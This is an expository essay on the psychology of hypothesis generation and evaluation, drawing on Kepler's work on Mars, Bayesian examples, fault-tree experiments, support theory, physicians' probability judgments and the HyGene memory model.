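# How people fail to think of the right hypothesis, and what widening the set they consider achieves

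## Considering a hypothesis and weighing it are different steps

Hypothesis generation is the process by which candidate explanations come to mind, and hypothesis evaluation is the process of judging how well the evidence supports them. Psychologists have studied both since the 1950s, at first through experiments on how people learn rules. A doctor with a feverish patient generates hypotheses when she thinks of influenza and perhaps malaria, and evaluates them when she works out which fits the symptoms better. If she settles on the wrong disease, she may have misjudged the evidence, or she may have judged it well but never thought of the right disease. Weighing the symptoms more carefully would correct only the first mistake.

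The hypothesis set consists of the explanations a person actually has in mind when judging a question. All other possibilities belong to the catch-all, the category "anything else". In *Hypothesis Testing and Evaluation*, McKenzie adds a testing stage between generation and evaluation, in which a doctor decides what to ask the patient or which laboratory tests to order. That choice also depends on her hypothesis set, since she will seldom order a test for a disease she has not thought of.

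### Kepler and the orbit of Mars

The astronomer Johannes Kepler spent 1601 to 1605 trying to find the path of Mars. He had inherited Tycho Brahe's observations, the most accurate yet made. Astronomers had built planetary paths out of circles for some two thousand years, and Kepler started with a circle too.

Kepler's first model put Mars on a circle with the Sun off centre, and had the planet move so that its angular speed looked constant from a point that was neither the Sun nor the centre. *Kepler's Astronomia Nova* (2014), Tufts University course notes on the book in which Kepler published the work, describes the calculation. He fitted the model to four observations, which took 70 rounds of trial and error, and then checked it against eight others. The average error was about 50 seconds of arc and the largest was a little over two minutes of arc, a minute being a sixtieth of a degree.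 That was as accurate as Tycho's data allowed, but the model was false because it put the centre of the orbit in the wrong place. When Kepler moved the centre to where the measured distances between Mars and the Sun required it, the predicted directions were off by up to eight minutes. Astronomers before Tycho tolerated errors of ten minutes and would not have seen a problem.

Kepler then gave up the point of constant angular speed and kept the circle. Errors of about eight minutes of arc appeared again, and his distance measurements put the true orbit inside the circle by roughly 800 parts in 152,500, with an uncertainty of only 100 to 200 parts. Even so, he hesitated for about two years before abandoning the circle, first for an oval and then for the ellipse.

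Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017), in *Where do hypotheses come from?*, attribute Kepler's delay in reaching the ellipse to a failure to generate the hypothesis. He worked through several other shapes first, so he cannot simply have compared the circle with the ellipse and preferred the circle. He blamed the "millstones (as it were) of circularity" to which common opinion had bound him. His evaluation was strict, since he rejected a model that predicted directions well.

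Kepler wrote the book as though it followed the order of his research, but a later study of his manuscripts showed that it does not. Historians also differ on how he reached the ellipse. According to MacTutor's *Kepler's Planetary Laws*, he constructed a curve by geometry without knowing what it was, then recognised it as an ellipse through a condition he had met in Archimedes. According to the website Kepler's Discovery, he proposed the ellipse first, computed positions from it, and presented them as if he had measured them. He did not find the ellipse by plotting measured points in either account. The historian William Donahue, whom the website quotes, considers the measurements too imprecise for that, though they were good enough to rule out the circle.

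### Bayes' rule with a hypothesis missing

Bayes' rule is the standard account of ideal evaluation. In words, the probability of a hypothesis after the evidence is proportional to its probability before the evidence, multiplied by how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. In symbols, for a hypothesis h, evidence d and a set of hypotheses H:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) P(h′), where the sum runs over every h′ in H.

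In Bayes' rule, P(h) is the prior, P(d | h) the likelihood and P(h | d) the posterior. Dividing by the sum of P(d | h)P(h) over every hypothesis in the set H makes the posteriors add up to one. The rule takes H as given, so it assigns no probability to a hypothesis missing from H.

Suppose three hypotheses could explain a piece of evidence. Before we see the evidence, A is the most likely, B is less likely, and C is very unlikely, but C fits the evidence far better than the other two.

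| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior, C in the set | Posterior, C missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.47 | none |
| Sum | 1.0 | | 0.17 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With all three in the set, C comes out on top at 0.47. A person who never thought of C divides by 0.09 instead of 0.17 and ends up two-thirds confident in A, which deserves about one-third. Yet A is exactly twice as probable as B in both columns. The reason is that the bottom of the fraction is the same for every hypothesis and cancels when one divides the posterior of A by that of B:

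P(A | d) / P(B | d) = P(d | A) P(A) / [P(d | B) P(B)].

C does not appear in this expression, so the narrower calculation contains no arithmetical error that a colleague could find. Its posteriors add up to one and are in the right proportion to each other.

The evidence had a probability of only 0.1 under both A and B, but that is weak grounds for suspecting that both are wrong, because detailed evidence is improbable even under the true hypothesis. Any particular order of a fairly shuffled pack of cards is extremely unlikely, and nobody concludes that the shuffle was crooked. A poor fit does sometimes raise suspicion, as Kepler's eight-minute discrepancy did. Here, though, 0.1 looks bad next to C's 0.8, and only someone who has thought of C can make that comparison.

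Reserving some probability for a catch-all doesn't help much either. Suppose someone who hasn't thought of C gives "anything else" a prior of 0.1. To update that figure, she needs the probability of the evidence if "anything else" is true. She could only work that out by thinking of C, because she can't get a definite prediction from an unnamed possibility. Her result therefore depends on a guess. If she guesses 0.1, the catch-all stays at 0.1 and A stays at 0.6, but if she guesses 0.8, the catch-all rises to 0.47.

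Bonawitz and Griffiths (2010), in *Deconfounding Hypothesis Generation and Evaluation in Bayesian Models*, model this as a simple procedure. The learner draws a limited set of hypotheses and applies Bayes' rule within it, so every hypothesis left out gets a posterior of zero. They show that if hypotheses come to mind independently of one another, the learner's answers still approximate Bayes' rule over the full set, but with a prior proportional to p(h) × q(h), where p(h) is how plausible the learner finds a hypothesis and q(h) is the chance of generating it. A person who finds C plausible but rarely thinks of it can therefore choose C about as often as a person who thinks of it at once but finds it far-fetched, and researchers cannot tell the two apart from their final answers alone.

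### Designs that separate the two steps

Experimenters get around this by changing what people have to do for themselves. The most direct method is to give some participants the full set of hypotheses and ask others to produce their own. Difficulty in weighing evidence should trouble both groups, whereas difficulty in generation should trouble only the people left to themselves. (People do tend to judge better when someone supplies the hypotheses.)

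Researchers can also record which hypotheses people voice, for instance by asking them to write down an explanation after every new observation. Early experiments on learning gave cruder evidence of which hypotheses people were considering. McKenzie describes studies in which participants performed at chance level until they found the correct rule and almost perfectly from then on, while some presumably bright and motivated people never learned the rule despite many trials with feedback. If people had considered the rule from the start and slowly gathered evidence for it, one would expect steady improvement.

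A recognition test is the most informative addition. The experimenter first asks participants to state the rule in their own words, then shows them the right rule among several wrong ones and asks them to rate each. Participants who failed to produce the right rule but rate it highly when they see it were already able to evaluate it. Those who still prefer a wrong rule have trouble evaluating rules, whether or not they also had trouble thinking of the right one.

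Bonawitz and Griffiths tested both whether people could come up with the right rule and how they rated it when it was shown to them. Forty students at Berkeley read a short story, presented as part of an unrelated survey, about teachers who learned to predict the winners of a playground game. In one version the teachers succeeded by lining the children up by height, in the other by shirt colour. The students then handled blocks that sometimes lit one another up. The hidden rule was that stronger blocks lit weaker ones, so the story about height hinted at the right kind of rule. Of the students who read that story, 65% produced the rule, compared with 35% of the others. The students then rated four candidate rules, and the two groups gave the correct one nearly the same rating, 5.3 and 5.6 out of 7. Even the students who had failed to find the rule rated it 4.9 on average, compared with 3.3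 for the wrong rules.

An effect on generation alone would produce this pattern, but the numbers are small. The gap between 65% and 35% is six people, and it just misses the usual .05 threshold for statistical significance (p = .058). The ratings were equal, but groups this size could also differ modestly without the study detecting it.

### Brockbank and Walker's fishing lures

Brockbank and Walker (2022), in *Explanation impacts hypothesis generation, but not evaluation, during learning*, applied the same logic to the question of why people who explain things to themselves while they study tend to learn more. Explaining could bring better hypotheses to mind, or it could make people judge good hypotheses more favourably.

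In their first experiment, 86 students tried to work out which fishing lures catch fish. Each lure was two stacked shapes, which varied in form and colour and sometimes carried a purple dot. Only lures with a pointed shape at the bottom (a triangle, a diamond or a four-pointed star) caught fish. Every student saw the same eight lures and learned whether each one caught a fish. After each lure, half the students had to explain in writing why it might have succeeded or failed, while the other half had to describe it. Nothing else differed between the groups.

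The experimenters then removed the evidence from the screen and asked for the single best rule. Of the explainers, 51.2% gave a correct rule, compared with 18.6% of the describers (p = .003). Answers that listed the three shapes without calling them pointy also counted as correct. In a second task, sorting eight new lures, 54% of explainers and 30% of describers made no mistakes.

For the evaluation task, the students saw the evidence on screen again and rated six rules they were given from 1 to 7. One was the true rule. Another, "a yellow shape or a diamond on the bottom", was clumsier but also matched all eight lures, at least on one reading of its wording. In a simple comparison, the explainers rated the true rule slightly higher (p = .045), but an analysis that allowed for differences in how generously individuals rate found no effect of explaining. Both groups rated the true rule close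 to the top of the scale, which left little room for a difference to show.

Brockbank and Walker therefore ran the evaluation part again by itself, with 164 students. They worried that asking everyone for the best rule beforehand had made the describers think like explainers, so they dropped that question. They also widened the scale to 100 points, shuffled the order of the rules, and added two appealing but inaccurate rules, such as one about bright colours being easier to see under water. Explainers gave the true rule 81.1 on average and describers gave it 84.9. The difference was well within chance and, if anything, ran against the idea that explaining sharpens evaluation. Explainers did not rate the appealing rules reliably higher than describers did. In both groups, the less appealing rules were rated higher the more lures they fitted. The sample was large enough to have a good chance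 of detecting an effect the size of the one hinted at in the first experiment, but could have missed a much smaller one.

What the students wrote during the trials suggests how explaining helped. Explainers mentioned about one feature per lure, compared with nearly four for describers, but they were far more likely to use abstract terms such as "pointy" or "round" and to propose a mechanism, for example that a piece was too round for a fish to latch onto. Among the explainers, those who used a larger share of abstract terms were more likely to find the rule. Better attention does not seem to account for the explainers' advantage, because the two groups did equally well when asked which lures they had seen before.

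The result applies more narrowly than the paper's title implies. The true rule was broad, abstract and in line with what people know about hooks, which is the sort of rule that explaining had favoured in earlier studies. Brockbank and Walker cite other work in which explaining made learners less attentive to evidence against a broad generalisation. Where the true rule is messy and has exceptions, encouraging tidy hypotheses could lead people away from it. The students could also see all the evidence while rating, so evaluation was easy. In an earlier study of statistics problems, explaining helped even people who already had the correct procedure, which suggests that it can aid evaluation when evaluation is hard.

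### Where the boundary blurs

A participant in these experiments counts as having generated a rule only if she writes it down as her best one. The task therefore can't distinguish someone who thought of pointed shapes at the third lure and soon dropped the idea from someone who never thought of them. Producing a best rule also takes some evaluation, as both pairs of researchers acknowledge, so the production task measures generation and evaluation together. The reason to attribute the difference to generation is that both groups scored similarly on the separate rating task.

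Dasgupta and colleagues propose a model in which the two steps are harder to separate. A person holds one hypothesis at a time, and when another candidate comes up, she compares the two by multiplying each one's prior by its likelihood. She always switches to a better candidate, and she switches to a worse one with a probability equal to the candidate's product divided by the current hypothesis's. In the example above, a person holding A (0.06) will always move to C (0.08) if C comes up, and will move to B (0.03) half the time. A person holding C will move to B three times in eight. In this model a rejected candidate does not count as generated, although she must have weighed it to reject it. If people work anything like this, some of the hypotheses that "never occurred" to them did occur, but too briefly for them to report.

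In the model by Dasgupta and colleagues, the hypotheses people generate depend on how they evaluate the ones they already have. Someone with a strong hypothesis rejects most new ones and so considers few alternatives, while someone with a weak one accepts more. In the analysis by Bonawitz and Griffiths, by contrast, each hypothesis comes to mind regardless of how good the previous ones were. If Dasgupta and colleagues are right, anything that changes how highly people rate their present explanation will also change which others they consider, and a single round of ratings at the end of an experiment will not detect this. People's choice of tests can also limit which hypotheses they consider, since someone who mostly tries cases that should fit her current idea may miss the observation that would have prompted another.

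Kepler later wrote that the truth he had "rejected and chased away" had "returned by stealth through the back door". Dasgupta and colleagues connect this remark with an oval that he tried and discarded, and say he reached the ellipse seven years later. That cannot be right if all his work on Mars took place from 1601 to 1605. Whatever the interval, the ellipse was missing from his hypothesis set for most of that time, but by his own account he had also, at some point, considered the truth and rejected it.

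## Why people underrate what a list leaves out

Experiments since the 1970s indicate that people reserve too little probability for the catch-all. They give "anything else" much less probability than they give the same possibilities when someone names them, and they assign the difference to whatever is on the list.

### Cars that won't start

Engineers assess how a complicated system might fail by using a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. The assessment can go wrong if the diagram leaves out a cause. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, a chapter on how people perceive risk, mention the nuclear reactor at Browns Ferry in Alabama. Its five emergency cooling systems should have worked independently, but their control cables ran close together and a single fire damaged all five.

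The same three psychologists had already tested whether people notice a missing branch. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012), in *Fault Trees*, a reprint of their 1978 paper, describe experiments with a tree for a car that fails to start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Students were asked to imagine 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and to divide these delays among the branches by cause. Two other groups saw a shortened tree, with three of the six named branches missing. The instructions warned everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

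| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | Without starting system, ignition and mischief (29 students) | Without battery, fuel and engine (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
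| What "all other problems" should have received | – | 46.8% | 61.1% |

Students who saw the full tree gave the starting system, the ignition and mischief a combined 39%. Students who didn't see those branches should have added the 39 points to "all other problems", raising it from 7.8% to 46.8%. They gave it only 14% and spread the rest of the 39 points over the battery, the fuel system and the engine. Removing the three branches from the full-tree answers and scaling up the others to total 100% gives 43% for the battery, 32% for fuel, 12% for the engine and 13% for "all other problems", which is almost exactly what these students answered. The same thing happened in the Bayes example, where C's probability was split between A and B in proportion to their own probabilities.

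The students who saw no battery, fuel or engine branch should have assigned 61.1% of starting failures to "all other problems", but they assigned only 22.7%. Slovic and colleagues report that in a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall probability of a car failing to start than people who saw the full tree.

The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics averaging about 15 years of experience. Thirteen saw the full tree and sixteen saw one without the starting system, ignition and mischief. The first group gave "all other problems" 6%. The second should have given it 44.1% but gave it 21.5%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as laypeople, which seems a little harsh. The mechanics moved about two-fifths of the omitted causes' probability to the catch-all, while students who saw the same shortened tree moved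 about a sixth. The groups were small, so the size of the mechanics' advantage is uncertain.

Nobody in these experiments counted real breakdowns. The 46.8% comes from the estimates of other students who saw the full tree, so the comparison can show whether people answer consistently but not how often cars fail for unlisted reasons. The full tree named only six branches, so it may have left out important causes too. If it did, 7.8% was probably too low for the same reason that 14% was.

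Dubé-Rioux and Russo found in 1988 that managers show the effect too, as students and mechanics do. They reduced it by having the managers extend the tree themselves. The managers already knew of causes that they didn't take into account until they had to write them down.

### Support theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They suggested that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, whereas in ordinary probability theory an event has the same probability however it is described. "Gastrointestinal disease" covers the same cases as "food poisoning, stomach flu or any other gastrointestinal disease", yet people may judge the longer description more probable. Describing a category by naming some of its members in this way is called unpacking.

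The theory has a simple formula. When a person judges whether A is true rather than B, and exactly one of them must be, her probability for A is:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

Here s(A) is the support for A. *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* (Brenner and Koehler, 1999) defines support as the strength of the evidence for a hypothesis, as the person perceives it. Support can come from remembered cases, resemblance to a typical example or a deliberate argument. Multiplying every support by the same number leaves the probabilities unchanged.

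Suppose that A is a category with two parts, A1 and A2. The theory then holds that:

s(A) ≤ s(A1 or A2) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2)

Brenner and Koehler illustrate this with Joe, who may fly to Miami this year. People give more support to "Joe will fly to Miami for business or for pleasure" than to "Joe will fly to Miami", though the longer description adds only the reasons one would assume anyway. It may remind people of a possibility they had neglected, such as a conference, or make them give more weight to one they already had in mind. Total support tends to be higher still when people judge the business trip and the holiday in separate questions. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, compare the effect to measuring a coastline, whose measured length increases as the map gets more detailed.

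Psychologists call this pattern subadditivity: people give a category a lower probability than the total they give its parts when each is named separately. Two other results from the car experiments fit it. Fischhoff and colleagues found that adding detail to the tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects, and that splitting one branch into two made people rate that problem as more important.

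Suppose that a car won't start and that there are only four possible causes. The driver's support is 4 for a dead battery and 3, 3 and 2 for the other causes. If she sees all four, she gives the battery a probability of 4/12, or 0.33. If she has to judge the battery against "something else", she lumps the other three causes together. Suppose that the lump gets only half the support its members would have had separately, 4 instead of 8. She then gives the battery 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.50.

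| Cause | Support | Probability with all four named | Probability against "something else" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 4 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Fuel | 3 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Ignition | 3 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Starter | 2 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Total | 12 | 1.00 | 1.59 |

Each of the four judgments in the last column looks reasonable on its own, and only someone who asks all four questions, whether of one person or several, will see that the answers add up to 1.59. Naming even one alternative reduces the error. If the driver judges the battery against "fuel trouble or something else", fuel gets its full support of 3, the other two causes still get half of theirs, and the battery's probability drops to 4 / (4 + 3 + 2.5) = 0.42.

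The discount can vary between judgments. Brenner and Koehler describe an earlier model in which the weight of the lump is 1 − β × s(A), where A is the focal hypothesis (the one the question is about) and β is a positive number. The better supported the focal hypothesis is, the less carefully people go through the alternatives. If a popular politician is running for re-election, for instance, people may ask themselves why she might lose without considering each challenger's strengths. If β is 0.1, the four judgments about the car total 1.30. If the support for every cause then doubles, they total 1.87, although the probabilities with all four causes named do not change.

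Koehler, Brenner and Tversky tested this with a murder story that had five suspects. Some judgments of guilt followed a version that barely implicated anyone, and others followed one with stronger evidence against every suspect. The suspects' probabilities of guilt added up to more when the evidence was stronger. If people reason this way, an investigator who collects incriminating facts about everybody will think each suspect more likely to be guilty than before, which cannot be right for all of them.

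The formula also gives a better comparison between the students and the mechanics. It can be applied by treating the percentages from the full tree as supports and assuming that the named branches keep theirs when the others are removed. The battery, fuel and engine then have a combined support of 53.3. On the shortened tree these three received 85.7% of the answers and "all other problems" received 14%, so the support for "all other problems" must have been about 8.7. The same problems had a support of 46.8 on the full tree, and dividing 8.7 by 46.8 gives a weight of 0.19. The students who saw no battery, fuel or engine branch gave the catch-all a bigger share, but their weight is also 0.19. Students thus gave the missing causes about a fifth of the support they had on the full tree, whichever branches were missing, while the mechanics, with a weight of 0.35, gave them about a third.

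Tversky and Koehler also found that subadditivity is stronger when people judge probabilities than when they judge frequencies. The students in the car experiments estimated how many delays out of 100 each branch caused, so judging frequencies did not prevent their error.

### Doctors and their patients' chances

Redelmeier and colleagues tested the theory on medical judgments. They gave 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University a description of a 67-year-old retired farmer who had come to hospital with a heart attack and showed no complications. Each physician judged the probability of only one outcome. The average answers were 14% for dying during this hospital stay, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living more than one year but less than ten, and 69% for surviving more than ten years. The four outcomes cover every possibility without overlapping, so the averages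 should have added up to 100%. They added up to 164%, with a 95% confidence interval from 134% to 194%.

Subadditivity alone cannot show which judgments are wrong, because the estimate for the named outcome might be too high or the estimates for the unnamed ones too low. In this case, all four average estimates were higher than the frequencies in the medical literature, so the physicians overestimated whichever outcome they were judging.

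When there are only two possibilities, support theory's formula rules out a general tendency to exaggerate whichever one people are asked about, since P(A rather than B) and P(B rather than A) have the same denominator and must add up to one. Redelmeier and colleagues gave the farmer's case to 149 medical students in Toronto. They asked half for the probability that he would survive his stay in hospital and the other half for the probability that he would die during it. The answers were 78% and 21%, a total of 99%. If the students had exaggerated whichever outcome they were asked about, the total would have been well above 100%. Each outcome had a single, obvious alternative, and the students gave that alternative enough weight. In Tel Aviv, by contrast, the probabilities given for the three outcomes in which the farmer left hospital alive added up to 150%.

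The probabilities people assign to a hypothesis and its complement do not always add up to one. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals both above one and below one (superadditivity), and proposed an extension of support theory to allow for this.

The other two medical studies are closer to everyday diagnosis. In one, 59 hospital doctors in training at Stanford read about a 22-year-old actress with 12 hours of pain in the lower right of her abdomen, whose last period was four weeks earlier. Half of them divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a list that also named appendicitis, kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50%, but those with the long list gave the same diseases a total of 69%, divided among the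 three added diagnoses and "none of the above". Gastroenteritis got 31% on the short list, about twice the 16% it got on the long one.

In the last study, 148 medical students made a decision about a 43-year-old journalist with a fever and a headache who had been taking steroids for years for lupus, an autoimmune disease. For half the students, the description ended by saying that many diagnoses were possible, including sinusitis. For the other half, the same sentence also named four more serious conditions, such as an infection inside the skull and bleeding around the brain. Of the students who saw only sinusitis, 20% chose a head scan, compared with 32% of those who saw the longer list (p < .05). The patient and the range of possible diseases were the same in both versions.

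### Forgotten, or just discounted?

The simplest explanation is that people forget what the list leaves out. If so, they would fail to generate the missing hypotheses but evaluate the others soundly. The managers who extended the tree fit this explanation, and the Stanford doctors may have overlooked pelvic inflammatory disease. It is harder to believe that many of the doctors forgot appendicitis when the patient had its textbook sign, pain in the lower right abdomen.

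Redelmeier and colleagues attribute the Tel Aviv result to attention, because it cannot come from forgetting. The four outcomes are stretches of a single time line, and a physician judging whether the farmer will live more than ten years surely knows that he might die sooner. But naming a stretch of time makes the reasons for it more vivid. "More than ten years" may make her think of a fit farmer with no previous illness, while "within one year" may remind her of patients who had a second heart attack soon after going home. The alternatives are all in her hypothesis set, but nobody has asked her to look for evidence for them. This is a fault of evaluation, and reminding her that the alternatives exist would not be enough to correct it.

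People may also treat a list as a hint. A doctor asked about one outcome may suppose that whoever wrote the question had some reason to ask about it. Likewise, someone looking at a fault tree may trust that it includes everything important, and it would then be sensible to give "all other problems" a small share. Redelmeier and colleagues accept that such beliefs may contribute, but they give three reasons to think that these beliefs do not fully explain the effect. First, a hint should raise the estimate for the named outcome even when there are only two possibilities, but the Toronto students' answers added up to 99%. Second, the physicians in Tel Aviv knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes. Third, the effect also appeared in non-medical experiments where people knew that chance had picked the hypothesis. In one of these, people took the last digit of their own telephone number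 and estimated the percentage of couples who have that many children, and their estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

These replies concern probability judgments, so the study of the journalist with the headache is still open to doubt. Its sentence about possible diagnoses reads like part of the case notes. A student who sees bleeding around the brain mentioned there might reasonably order the scan because they take the mention as a colleague's advice to check for it.

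In a more direct test using fault trees, *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) compared three explanations for the low estimates of "all other problems". The first was availability, the ease with which something comes to mind, which people often use to judge how probable it is. The second was ambiguity about where a cause belongs. For example, a driver who thinks of worn spark plugs and finds no ignition branch may count them under "engine" instead of "all other problems". The third was credibility, the trust that people place in whoever made the tree. They varied how credible the story behind the tree was, had people come up with causes of failure to measure availability, and had them sort causes into categories to measure ambiguity.

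They found that availability had the widest effect, and that ambiguity made the error worse whenever the designers of a tree could not remove it. Credibility explained none of the error, even though the participants had clear expectations about what a credible fault tree looks like. This is good evidence against the hint explanation for fault trees. The effect of ambiguity also means that some of the probability that seemed to be missing in the original experiments may have been assigned to other branches. Students who filed an ignition problem under "engine" had thought of it, but counted it in a different place from the one the researchers expected.

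Availability can work in two ways, however, because people may judge by the causes they recall or by how easily those causes came to mind. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) reports four experiments on the difference. People who came up with more reasons for failure gave a smaller share to "all other problems" than people who came up with fewer, which is the opposite of what we would expect if forgetting were the whole problem. Producing many reasons felt difficult, and people seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that such problems were rare.

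In the later experiments, people who knew little about the subject judged by how easy the recall felt, whereas people who knew more judged by what they had recalled. The more knowledgeable participants were also more accurate and less biased, although, like the mechanics, they still underrated the catch-all. Asking people to extend a list is therefore likely to work better with experienced managers than with novices, who may struggle to think of a fifth or sixth cause and conclude that few are left.

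## How hypotheses are retrieved from memory

People can only add causes that they recall to a list. What they recall depends on what they have met before, how well they remember it and how long they search their memory. In *Diagnostic hypothesis generation and human judgment*, Thomas, Dougherty and colleagues (2008) propose a model of this process called HyGene, short for hypothesis generation. They intend it to cover doctors thinking of diseases, auditors tracing accounting errors and laypeople making sense of everyday events.

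### The HyGene model

In the HyGene model, a patient's shortness of breath and congestion cue the doctor's memories of past patients. Each memory is a string of features. Its similarity to the present case is the number of features that match minus the number that differ, divided by the number recorded in either case. The model then cubes the similarity to get the memory's activation, so close matches count for far more than loose ones. If ten features are on record, a past patient who matches on nine of them has a similarity of 0.8 and an activation of 0.51, while one who matches on seven has a similarity of 0.4 and an activation of only 0.06. Memories with activation below a threshold drop out. Sprenger, Dougherty and colleagues set this threshold at 0.166 in *Implications of Cognitive Load for Hypothesis Generation and Probability Judgment* (2011). In this example, that excludes every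 patient who matches on fewer than eight features.

The remaining cases blend into a composite, and the more active cases contribute more to it. The doctor's general knowledge has one entry for each disease she knows, and the composite activates each entry according to how well the two match. The entry for a common disease will usually be more active than the entry for a rare one that fits equally well, because she has seen more cases of the common disease.

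Diseases then come to mind one at a time, at random, each with a probability proportional to its activation. A disease enters working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once, only if it is more active than the weakest disease already there. The diseases in working memory are the model's "leading contenders". Each draw that produces nothing new, for instance because asthma has come up again, counts as a failure, and the search stops when the failures exceed a fixed number.

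The number of failures the doctor tolerates can represent time pressure, or how much effort she is willing to make. Suppose only three diseases fit the symptoms, their chances of coming up on any draw are 70%, 25% and 5%, and working memory has room for all three. If the doctor tolerates ten failures, as in the simulations by Sprenger and colleagues, she misses the third disease about 51% of the time. If she is in a hurry and tolerates only three, she misses it about 74% of the time.

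Finally, the doctor judges how probable a disease is by dividing its strength in memory by the total strength of all the diseases she has in mind. Support theory uses the same formula, but HyGene also specifies where the support comes from and which alternatives count. The diseases she has in mind also determine what she asks or tests next.

### Why a small working memory inflates probabilities

HyGene implies that people who can hold fewer hypotheses will give each one a higher probability. A simplified calculation shows why. Sprenger and colleagues simulated two patterns of eight hypotheses, which can be thought of as how often a customer orders each of eight dishes at a diner. In the balanced pattern, he orders the dishes 10, 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 1 times, or 37 times in all. In the unbalanced pattern, he orders three dishes 15, 10 and 7 times, and the other five once each.

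Suppose that a dish's strength in memory equals its number of orders, and that a person judging one dish compares it only with the most popular of the others. A dish with 5 of the 37 orders has a true share of 14%. The favourite has 10 orders, so the person judges the dish's share to be 5/15, or 33%. The table shows the sum of the judgments for all eight dishes, which should be 100%.

| Dishes held in mind, including the one being judged | Balanced pattern | Unbalanced pattern |
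|---|---|---|
| 2 | 257% | 163% |
| 4 | 155% | 112% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% |

A small working memory does more harm in the balanced pattern, because the dishes it leaves out are nearly as popular as those it keeps, whereas most of the dishes left out in the unbalanced pattern hardly matter. The full HyGene simulations also gave higher totals for the balanced pattern and for smaller working memories, but the effect of memory size was modest.

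### How few hypotheses people produce

Long before HyGene, the psychologist Charles Gettys and his students at the University of Oklahoma found that people search for a few strong candidates rather than a complete list. *Hypothesis Generation* (Gettys, Manning and colleagues, 1980), a report on three years of experiments for the US Navy, describes an earlier study by Gettys and Fisher in which participants looked for new hypotheses mostly when new evidence contradicted the ones they had. They seemed to add a hypothesis only if it could compete with the best they already had, rather than whenever it met a fixed standard of plausibility. As a result, they could reject a hypothesis that they would have accepted at the start.

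The Oklahoma group also found that people do not use all the evidence as a cue. In one experiment, people saw up to six pieces of information, and the results suggested that two or three were enough to bring a hypothesis to mind. People then checked the hypothesis against the rest. In another experiment, participants were given a list of hypotheses that contradicted the evidence and marked those that had crossed their minds. The researchers estimated that people thought of 1.83 such hypotheses on average before they found one that fitted. Checking took about 0.7 seconds for each additional piece of information, compared with 1.8 seconds for retrieving, so people discard some hypotheses within seconds.

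This process yields few hypotheses. For one set of problems, the researchers picked the three hypotheses they considered most plausible. Only 19.9% of participants came up with all three, though 92% came up with at least one. For his dissertation, *Hypothesis generation in an automobile malfunction inference task*, Tom Mehle asked professional mechanics and students who knew something about cars to think aloud about what might be wrong with a car. The mechanics averaged 3.36 hypotheses per problem and the students 3.43. When Mehle combined everyone's hypotheses and removed the illogical ones, he had 17.8 per problem, and a statistical model estimated the full number at 21.5. A typical person had thought of roughly a sixth to a fifth of the possibilities.

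Mehle could not tell, however, how many of the missing hypotheses were worth considering, since a mechanic can sensibly ignore far-fetched faults. In other experiments, the Oklahoma group used a task for which they could calculate the true probabilities. They told participants which courses a student had taken, asked for the student's possible majors, and calculated the probability of each major from 166,858 enrolment records. The instructions said to ignore any major with a probability below 2%. A person who followed them perfectly would have produced a list with an 88.9% chance of containing the right major. The student participants' lists had a 47.7% chance, and those of the university's professional curriculum advisers had a 50.6% chance.

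The advisers did only slightly better than the students, but this is weak evidence about expertise in general. The researchers deliberately chose tasks that students could do, which excluded problems that require specialist knowledge. An experienced doctor, for example, can think of diseases that a layperson has never heard of.

People were also far too confident in their lists. Mehle's participants estimated the probability that their hypotheses included the true cause. When he assigned these estimates to the hypotheses in the combined list, they added up to 5.04 instead of 1. In the task about majors, participants overestimated the probability of their own hypotheses even more than that of hypotheses the experimenters had supplied. Gettys and colleagues suggest that people who write a list use up most of the alternatives they can think of, so few come to mind when they judge what the list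 omits. If so, thinking hard about a list may make it seem more complete than it is.

People vary a good deal in how many good hypotheses they think of. In another experiment in the series, participants produced about three per problem, out of at least 26. Their scores correlated at 0.51 with scores on a test that asks for unusual uses of household objects, such as a coat hanger, but only weakly with general intelligence and academic achievement. The two skills that seemed to matter were noticing an object's less obvious properties (a coat hanger is long, thin and fire-resistant) and thinking of uses that fit them. People who scored low on both skills produced 2.15 good hypotheses per problem, compared with 3.6 for people who scored high on both. This fits the idea that hypotheses come from cues, since someone who finds more properties in the evidence has more cues to search memory with.

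### Memory capacity and distraction

If working memory limits how many alternatives people compare with a hypothesis, people with more working memory should judge that hypothesis less probable. According to Sprenger and colleagues, Dougherty and Hunter's *Probability judgment and subadditivity* (2003) and a later study found that people compared more hypotheses when they had a larger working memory or more time to think. People also gave a hypothesis a lower probability when they compared it with more alternatives or stronger ones.

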